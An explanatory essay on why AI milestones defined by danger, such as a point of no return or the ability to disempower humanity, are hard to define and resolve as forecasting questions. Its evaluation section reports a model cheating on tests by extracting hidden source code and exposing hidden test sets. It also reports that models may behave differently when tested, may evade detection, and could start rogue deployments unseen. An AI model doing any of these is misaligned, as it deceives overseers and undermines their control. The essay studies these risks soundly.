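# Why AI Milestones Defined by Danger Are Hard to Observe and Resolve

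## What danger-defined milestones are and how forecasting questions are settled

A danger-defined milestone is a stage in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) identified by the harm it makes possible or unavoidable. One example is the point after which nobody can avert a catastrophe from AI. Another is the moment when AI systems could take power away from humanity if they tried. Forecasters and AI researchers put dates and probabilities on such milestones, as they do for technical and economic ones. But danger-defined milestones often lack an agreed way to check whether they have happened, which technical and economic milestones usually have. The difficulty begins before anyone makes a forecast, because somebody has to decide what would count as reaching the milestone.

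### Capability, impact and danger

A capability milestone concerns what AI systems can do, usually on a test. For example, OpenAI's GDPval is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that covers a wide range of real job tasks in the US economy. One milestone is the first model to match human professionals on it. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the benchmark came out, which anyone can check by looking at the scores.

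An impact milestone concerns what AI does to the world. Impact can lag behind capability. Epoch AI also points out that the economic effects of AI stayed muted even after models had caught up with the experts on GDPval. In August 2026 two groups bet on impact. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per capita grows by at least 15% within a single year, measured against its previous peak, by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win. The fast-growth side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the true chance is 20%.

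A danger milestone is defined by what AI could do to people, or by what people can no longer prevent. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when those working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Other writers ask when AI could cause disempowerment, meaning humanity's lasting loss of the power to decide its own future, with or without extinction.

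It is also possible to describe the dangerous machine instead of the dangerous moment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this with what he calls an APS system, which has three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
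- Agentic planning. It forms plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner on this definition but has no strategic awareness, since it models only the game. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that knowledge when it plans. Many smaller systems working together can qualify as one APS system.

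None of these properties is itself a harm. They belong to a danger milestone because Carlsmith chose them to identify the systems whose power-seeking should be taken seriously as a route to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. He calls the capability standard imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society. He does not assume that anyone can easily tell whether a given system plans. He also deliberately includes some weaker systems and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for risk, so even a confirmed APS system might not be very threatening.

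People ask for these dates anyway because they have to act on some view of them. Kokotajlo's example is career planning, where a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is a bad one if it will be too late in ten. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he held in 2026 that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path does not leave enough. This is a claim about which of two dates comes first. Carlsmith adds more generally that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even if they never state a forecast. Informed people also hold very different views. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep themselves going with no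 people alive. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They should probably not be making the same plans, and it would be useful to know which of them is right.

### How a forecasting question works

Guidance from Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast the same questions, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. It prefers a question about the score the United States will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question can be settled with a published number, but it is much narrower and fewer people would worry about the answer. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), from a forecasting site that grew out of a research project on the wisdom of crowds, acknowledges this tension between specificity and relevance. If a question covers only one or two well-specified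 scenarios, the event may happen in some other way and the forecast will have missed it. Questions about danger-defined milestones are like the one about collapse.

The resolution criteria, which appear below the headline, are the written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and its staff try to follow the text even where the spirit of the question seems to suggest a different answer. Small rules can decide the outcome. For instance, GJ Open normally uses the first published figure and ignores revisions, so growth first reported as 15.1% would clear a 15% threshold even if statisticians later revised it to 14.6%.

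Each question also has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can forecast, and an expected resolution date. These dates can be far apart. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) concerns growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. It opened in January 2020, closes in April 2061 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2100. Its 174 forecasters together put the chance at 58%, but few of them can expect to see the answer if the question doesn't resolve until 2100.

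On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Question writing*, they normally reject proposed questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though they make exceptions for important ones. For a few questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide. GJ Open may consult outside experts but makes the final decision itself. Deciding whether AI systems could overpower humanity would clearly take more than 15 minutes, so such a question would need one of these special arrangements.

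The answer may be yes, no, a number or a date. Metaculus administrators can also close a question without an answer. They resolve it as "Ambiguous" when what happened is too unclear, because reports conflict or no information exists. They mark it "Annulled" when what happened is clear enough but the question is not, either because its criteria didn't cover the outcome or because one of its assumptions failed. Nobody receives a score in either case. Such outcomes are not rare, even for everyday subjects. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. It estimates a rate of about 4% for questions from the automated system it describes, which covered topics such as court cases, regulations and hurricanes, all due within about three months.

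### Scores, and why one answer tells so little

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which GJ Open uses, adds up squared errors. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and therefore gives 30% to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

$$(1-0.7)^2 + (0-0.3)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.$$

If it does not happen, the score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for total confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. (Many researchers, Bosse and colleagues among them, count only one of the two squares, which halves all these numbers.)

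The score squares the errors so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A rule with this property is called proper. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% but reports 90% to look bold. She would score 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it did not, which averages 0.50 given her 70% belief. Reporting 70% would average 0.42, which is better because lower scores are better. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers scoring people by the probability they gave to the right answer, so that higher scores are better, and uses the example of rolling a six on a fair die. The true chance is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 5% averages 0.80, against 0.72 for one who reports the true chance.

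A proper rule rewards honesty, but it cannot show from one question whether the forecaster was any good. For that people look at calibration: of all the events to which she gave 70%, did about 70% happen? Bosse and colleagues measure the error by sorting forecasts into bins of similar probability and computing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k\,(f_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $n_k$ the number in bin $k$, $f_k$ the average forecast in that bin and $o_k$ the share of its events that happened. With a single question, $o_k$ can only be 0 or 1. A 70% forecast then looks miscalibrated whatever happens, and a reckless 99% looks superb if the event comes off.

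Judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many questions. If events really have a 70% chance, the share that happens in a batch of ten will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points, so ten questions are too few to distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%. With a hundred independent questions, the typical error falls below five points and the difference starts to show. There will never be a hundred independent points of no return, so evaluators have to rely on a forecaster's record on questions such as elections and court cases. It isn't obvious how well that skill carries over to danger-defined milestones.

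### Bad wording and missing evidence

It is easy to confuse whether a milestone is clearly worded with whether it is observable, meaning that people could tell it had been reached at the time or soon after.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that was hard to settle even though restaurants and their menus are easy to observe. Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to step in. More careful wording in 2016 would have prevented most of the trouble.

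A milestone can have a fairly clear meaning and still be hard to observe, and more detailed resolution criteria would not help with that. Writing in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the first point at which machines could keep some sector producing, however badly, without any humans. In AI research, this means that AI systems left to themselves would make some progress rather than get stuck. She thinks they would probably get stuck today, though she would not be totally shocked to learn that the milestone had already passed. Finding out would require handing the research over to the systems, and nobody will bother to do that when they might only barely cope.

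Metaculus' two ways of closing a question without an answer correspond roughly to these two failures. The restaurant bet had the kind of fault that leads to annulment, while a question about adequacy would be more likely to resolve as ambiguous.

Some danger-defined milestones have both problems. In another piece for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers forecasting the date when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together, and finds it confusing, partly because it is unclear what "takeover" includes. Better wording could clarify that, but "could" would still refer to an ability that might go unused. She prefers a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with the robots, factories and power plants behind them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is clearer, but a literal test would require every human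 to die, and Cotra expects a period in which people will not be sure whether such a population exists.

### When anyone could know

People would notice some milestones when they happen, such as a benchmark result or a year of 15% growth, although statisticians would need some months to measure the growth.

Other milestones would become visible only in hindsight. One may be Kokotajlo's point of no return, which could come years before anything that looks like a takeover. Forecasting platforms can partly handle late evidence. GJ Open generally closes a question as of the day the event occurred, not the day it was reported, and Metaculus asks for the date on which the criteria were met, even if the proof arrives later. Forecasts can still be scored after the delay, but anyone who wanted the date in order to plan gets it too late.

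Some milestones would be visible only through a catastrophe. For example, AI systems able to disempower humanity might show no clear sign of that ability until they used it. A forecasting question about the ability would then be resolved "yes" only when the event people wanted to be warned about happened, and there might be nobody left to record the answer or settle bets.

People might never see some milestones. AI systems might gain the ability to disempower humanity, make no attempt for a year, and then lose the ability as human defences improved. Humanity might also lose influence over the future so gradually that the loss has no clear date, a possibility Kokotajlo allows for. The answer "no" is hard to establish too, because an unused ability generates no news coverage. Bosse and colleagues observe that a lack of coverage is decent evidence that a high-profile event did not happen, but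 poor evidence about obscure events.

Which of these cases applies can depend on events as well as on the milestone. People would recognise the ability to disempower humanity at the time if a convincing test revealed it, and in hindsight if investigators uncovered a failed attempt. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof biases a question towards "no", and a question that only a catastrophe could resolve as "yes" has close to the heaviest burden possible. Many years of "no" on such a question would be weak evidence that AI had not gained the ability.

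## Stating the milestone: whose point of no return, and power over what

"The point of no return" and "AI can disempower humanity" leave out several details needed to date either milestone. People who fill in those details differently can forecast dates years apart while agreeing about everything that will happen.

### Too late before anything looks wrong

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued for planning around the point of no return, when the people he called "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to make a significant difference, rather than the day when AI systems hold firm political control, order humans about and monopolise violence. He argued that the point of no return could come years before that day, and even before more familiar milestones such as world output doubling within four years.

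He described three ways this could happen. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent but still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon have their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The rivals will deploy unaligned systems, which only another unaligned system could oppose. The conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent it.

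Another scenario involves only weak and narrow AI systems. They spread through the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. The systems make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. The people worried about risk wish they had done more research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.

In the remaining scenario, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise, and the factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools. Public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the risk reducers might also fall apart as a community, or get worse at working out what is true. They would then struggle to notice that they had lost their chance to reduce the risk.

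Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive long after their causes, so Ord recommends focusing on the time when people can still act. Kokotajlo later added that he meant only points of no return that AI brings about. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider the points of no return for nuclear war and pandemics.

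### The falling ball

Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, Zack Davis agreed that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome. But he thought the point of no return was a feature of somebody's plans rather than a fact about the world, because it makes sense only relative to a class of interventions.

Davis gives the example of a 1 kg ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what people have to stop it with. Suppose they have a net that can catch anything with a momentum below $X$ kg·m/s. A ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so the net can no longer catch it after $X/9.8$ seconds. A net with a limit of 19.6 kg·m/s works for two seconds, and one with a limit of 49 works for five. (Davis describes the limit as a force, but his arithmetic works for momentum.) He says it would be strange to treat the deadline as a known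 fact and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Other commenters showed that the date can be anywhere from 1837 to never, depending on the interventions people have in mind. One suggested that if nobody can ever align AI, the point of no return was 1837, and Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about his computing machine. Another pointed out that if every conceivable action counts, there is basically no such point, because somebody "could" always sit down and type out the code for a friendly AI.

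Davis also doubted that influence disappears at any identifiable moment, and thought it would be surprising and need an explanation if it did. He expected a continuous loss, which a historian could not date exactly, as they could a takeover. He told pessimists that on their own view most of the loss should already have happened, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

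Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the date relative to a "we", meaning a group or even one person with some influence now who might later have drastically less. He thought most readers had understood that. He also said that he measures the loss from present influence, so even if a group had far more influence five years ago, its point of no return comes when it loses most of the little it has left. On this definition the point cannot already be in the past. Davis still complained that the post mentioned gradual loss only as an afterthought, arguing that the loss is really gradual and any single date only approximates it.

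Davis seems right about the concept, and Kokotajlo mostly conceded the point while denying that he ever made the mistake. Kokotajlo's advice about slow career plans still holds, whether influence shrinks suddenly or smoothly. But "when is the point of no return?" does not work as a forecasting question, because two people who answer it may have different points of no return in mind.

### How far the date can move

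Some invented numbers show how much the missing details matter. Let a group's influence be the number of percentage points by which it could cut the risk of catastrophe if it did its best from then on. Suppose a group can cut the risk by 20 points today, perhaps from 50% to 30%, and that its influence halves every two years. After $t$ years its influence is

$$I(t) = 20 \times 2^{-t/2},$$

so it falls to a threshold of $s$ points after

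$$t = 2\log_2\!\left(\frac{20}{s}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

The same world can have three different dates for the point of no return. It is 4 years away if a "significant" reduction means falling to 5 points, and 6.6 years away if it means falling to 2. For a group that starts with 40 points, such as a government, falling to 5 takes 6 years.

A researcher who could cut the risk by only 4 points today has already passed her point of no return if the threshold is 5 points, which doesn't help her decide what to do next. Kokotajlo's rule avoids this by measuring from her current influence, but the date can then keep moving later. Suppose her influence halves every two years and counts as lost when three quarters of it has gone. In 2026, her point of no return is 2030. In 2028, measured from her influence that year, it is 2032. It stays four years away while her influence shrinks towards nothing.

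That may be acceptable for personal planning, since people can use only the influence they still have. But a forecasting question needs a fixed threshold, such as a quarter of the influence a named group had on 1 January 2026.

A forecast by Kokotajlo runs into this problem. In a comment under Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he gave about a 20% chance that the AI point of no return would come within five years. He said that if it did not seem to have happened by then, he would count that against his short timelines. The five years are nearly up, and in 2026 he was still proposing a plan to change the outcome, which suggests that he does not think the point has passed. But someone else could disagree by choosing a different "we", or by deciding that the influence left in 2026 is small compared with that in 2021.

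The threshold matters less if influence collapses quickly. If it halves every three months, the 20-point group falls to 5 points in six months and to 2 points in ten, and most planners could ignore the four-month difference. The scenario with the contained superhuman agent might look like this, because the outcome depends on how soon rivals finish their own versions. In the scenario with narrow AI spreading through the economy, influence seems to decline more gradually, so it crosses each threshold in a different year.

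Influence might also rise. One commenter observed that people are trying to shape outcomes they cannot yet see, and will know more and be able to do more later. An alarming accident could also restore a group's lost influence. If its influence fell below 5 points in 2030 and recovered to 10 in 2032, then 2030 was not a point of no return, even if everyone thought it was at the time.

### What "able to" means

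The other common milestone is the moment when AI systems become able to disempower humanity. Saying that they have reached it is a claim about what would happen if they tried. One premise in Dung's (2024) *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* is that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to do so by 2100, it will succeed by 2100. This is true by definition if "capable" means that an attempt would succeed. But people often use the word more loosely. A tennis player can be capable of beating the world champion and still lose nine matches out of ten. In that sense, a capable AI system might try to disempower humanity and fail.

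A more exact statement needs a probability. AI systems are able to disempower humanity at time $t$ if

$$\Pr(\text{disempowerment} \mid \text{attempt at } t,\ n,\ a,\ d) \;\ge\; p,$$

where $n$ is the number of copies running, $a$ is what they have access to, $d$ is the state of human defences, and $p$ is the chance of success that counts as being able.

Whether AI systems could seize power depends only partly on how clever they are. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) sets out why some people think they could, and its account relies heavily on circumstances. The systems would outnumber humans, work inside armies and economies, and already hold a great deal of power that people had handed to them. Even then, they might need to coordinate. Humans could try to shut down an aggressive system, and could use the AI systems they still controlled to help, which might be less advanced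 than the aggressor but could still narrow the gap. If no single system had a decisive lead, humans might also ally with some systems against others.

So the same model can be on either side of the milestone. A single copy on an isolated computer might have no chance, while a million copies running factories and weapons might have a good one. AI could reach the milestone without anyone training a new model, if companies and armies gave existing models more to do. Tests of dangerous abilities mostly measure the model, and provide much less information about $n$, $a$ and $d$.

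### When AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Bales argues that treating "AI becomes very powerful" and "humans become powerless" as one event confuses two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do many different things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other party loses out by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to, through wealth and health respectively. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. This argument is about power-to, so it does not by itself show that humans would lose anything.

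He distinguishes three things they might lose:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team too, but the players have consented to it and it is for their benefit, so it does not disempower them.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good day-to-day lives, with food and shelter, relationships and meaningful activity.
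- Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humans could keep power over their own lives while losing it over most of what happens elsewhere. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth might live well and govern themselves, so they would not be incapacitated, but they would have no say in almost everything that civilisation did. He leaves it somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment, since the answer partly depends on how bad it would be. Someone resolving a forecasting question about disempowerment would have to decide whether it counts.

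Domination raises a different problem because, on one account that Bales discusses, it requires only the ability to control people, whether or not anyone uses it. AI systems that had this ability and were under no pressure to consider human interests would plausibly already dominate humanity, so the date when AI could dominate humanity would be the same as the date when it did. Bales focuses on cases where AI systems actually use their power, which keeps the two dates separate.

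AI systems with a lot of power-to might take power over humans because they want human labour or want to stop humans from interfering. Bales points out that both motives require capabilities in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems cannot overpower people, and stronger ones may not need human workers or have any reason to fear human resistance. The zone might not exist. If it does, AI systems might pass through it, disempower people for a while and then leave them alone. They might also prefer to trade, as countries often do, because force is risky against opponents who can retaliate.

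Very strong systems could still harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources that people need. This is most likely if the systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system has such a goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date, but not if it only has to advise on one trade within the next minute. Bales assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power, but guesses that they won't seek it insatiably. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if one grants strong claims about AI goals and capabilities, but that the existing arguments for those claims are speculative. A forecaster can therefore predict very powerful AI by 2035 without predicting that humans will have lost power by then.

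### Losing influence when nothing attacks

The previous two sections assume that AI systems try to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose power without any such attempt. At present, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to hand the work to AI, and they will have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less weight to what their citizens want.

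People might lose power while they seem to be doing well. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, through investments or government payments, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Output grows quickly and elections continue. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People would notice by then, but they might no longer be able to do much about it.

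Kulveit and colleagues give no date at which influence is lost, and they list the key thresholds or tipping points as an open research question. They quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The handover, which people could still do something about, might not have as definite a date as the extinction.

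Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects opposition, political conflict and perhaps reversals. This is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to push back and argue that these can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if governments support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that resistance would usually fail, and Jedlička is right that many historical trends have changed direction. If he is also right about resistance, there might be more dramatic events to date, but it would be harder to know whether any particular loss was final.

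A question about whether AI systems could overthrow humanity "if they tried" does not cover loss of control without a deliberate takeover. Humanity might lose control this way even if AI systems never became able to overthrow it deliberately, and the question could then correctly resolve "no."

### What the statement has to specify

A usable statement about the point of no return has to name the group whose influence matters, along with the baseline and threshold. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Its control consists of a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, so the fall of any single institution would not mark the loss of that control. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because some humans would still be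 deciding, but nearly everyone would have lost their influence.

The definition also has to specify whether the AI systems would face the defences that exist on the date in question or the ones people would put together after seeing the first signs of trouble. It should also specify which side AI systems that work for humans would be on. Bales counts them as possible help against an aggressive system, but asking what would happen if all AI systems cooperated puts them on the aggressor's side. The milestone could have very different dates under these two assumptions.

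The milestone must also specify how long the loss has to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. It represents influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value describes only the situation at the time of assessment. Nobody can confirm by a deadline that a loss is permanent, so a practical question would have to use a fixed number of years or describe what recovery would require. Without such a rule, a six-month loss of control and an irreversible one could get the same answer.

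Finally, the statement needs a probability of success, which is easy to confuse with other probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that in 2035 a takeover attempt by AI systems would have at least a 50% chance of succeeding. She also thinks there is a 10% chance of an attempt that year, whether or not the systems are that capable. Her probability that AI takes over in 2035 is then at least $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 4%. She might reasonably answer 80% if asked how likely it is that AI could disempower humanity in 2035, but someone who wanted to know how likely this is to happen would need the much lower figure.

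## Why the evidence comes late or not at all

People can agree on exactly what a milestone means and still be unable to tell when AI reaches it, because several separate problems can delay the evidence. Some may delay it by a few weeks and others may prevent it from ever appearing, so it matters which ones apply to a particular milestone.

### Proof by attempt

The most direct way to prove that AI systems could do something harmful is to have them try it, and researchers can sometimes arrange an attempt that does no damage. A model that breaks into a copy of a web browser on an isolated computer could probably break into that browser elsewhere, because the software is the same.

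A model's ability to help build biological weapons is harder to test, because nobody will let it guide a team through building a new one. Evaluators instead test parts of the job, then judge whether a model that can do the parts could do the whole thing. Even that is difficult for disempowerment, because a laboratory can't reproduce the world's armies, governments and power companies.

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing. An agent could prove it has this ability by starting one, but if it did the job well, nobody would know, at least at first.

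### What a failed test leaves open

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators gave it the wrong tools, poor instructions or too little time.

Evaluators often work under tight limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and tested it on five tasks. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning work, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The outside testers of Mythos Preview were also short of time, so their results are only a lower bound.

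Rare successes are easy to miss. Suppose a model's attack succeeds on average once in every 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who try it 50 times have a 95% chance of seeing only failures. From those 50 failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6%. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts can expect ten successes. A 6% success rate is too low to be useful in most jobs, but one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

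A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

### A measure that ran out

Tests can also become too easy to measure anything. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counting length as the time a skilled human would need. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures, roughly

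$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To locate $h$, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails. If it succeeds at nearly everything, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can move it a long way.

This happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. The horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

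| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

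It isn't obvious how to score attempts in which a model cheats. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes would credit it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The choice is even harder for a milestone defined by danger, because skill at getting around restrictions is itself one of the abilities people worry about.

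METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably sensible, but an argument that assumes the trend has continued is little help to a forecaster who wants warning of a sudden jump.

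METR also found the model's bad behaviour partly reassuring. The cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, which suggested that its monitoring would catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that distinguishing this from a real improvement in behaviour takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

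### What happens inside the companies

AI companies use their newest models before outsiders can examine them. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up came from unreleased models that METR knew only by codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October.

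Somebody who looked only at released models could easily have missed how the pace of AI progress was changing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that the public models alone fit an account in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The latest internal models do not fit that account, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

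Outside investigators with access may still be unable to show others what they saw. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it.

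Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right. If so, secrecy is a lasting obstacle, because the details the public would need to confirm a dangerous acceleration could also help to cause one.

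### Changes that have to last

Some thresholds refer to a sustained change, and nobody can confirm one of those on the day it begins. Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by 1 point a month for years and then starts to rise by 2. Each monthly reading is off by about 2 points in a random direction. If analysts fit a straight line to $n$ monthly readings, the standard error of its slope is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}, \qquad \sigma = 2.$$

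After three readings the error is 1.4 points a month, which is larger than the change they are looking for. After six it is about 0.5, and the faster pace starts to look real. After twelve it is below 0.2, and few people would still doubt that the pace has increased. By then AI has been advancing at twice its old pace for a year.

Working out the cause takes even longer. Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration due to AI, so its staff have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. *Section 2* lists problems that came up in assessing Mythos Preview. The company could confidently trace some gains to human research advances, and early claims of large gains due to AI did not survive investigation. The measurement was also backward-looking, because the progress that led to Mythos Preview reflected help from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up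 only in its successors.

### What survivors can learn from quiet years

Suppose that twenty years pass without an AI catastrophe. It would be natural to treat each quiet year as evidence of safety. The objection is that nobody could ever observe a record with an extinction in it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. (Philosophers use "anthropic" for reasoning that starts from the fact that one exists to observe something. The term has nothing to do with the company.)

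In a simple version of the argument, a disaster strikes with probability $P$, and if it strikes it kills everyone with probability $Q$. Among the worlds where somebody is left to look back, the share with a disaster on record is

$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 90%, this comes to 9%. Survivors who took the frequency in their records at face value would think the disaster much less likely than it was.

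The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow does not bias estimates of risk in this way. The simplest reply is that the survivors have left out some evidence, namely that they survived. The disagreement comes down to how likely a clean record was. Someone who takes survival for granted would say

$$\frac{1-P}{1-PQ},$$

which equals 1 when $Q$ is 1, whatever $P$ may be. On that view, a record free of certain-death disasters provides no information at all. Someone who counts survival as part of the evidence would say $1-P$, which is the usual answer, and a clean record then counts in favour of safety.

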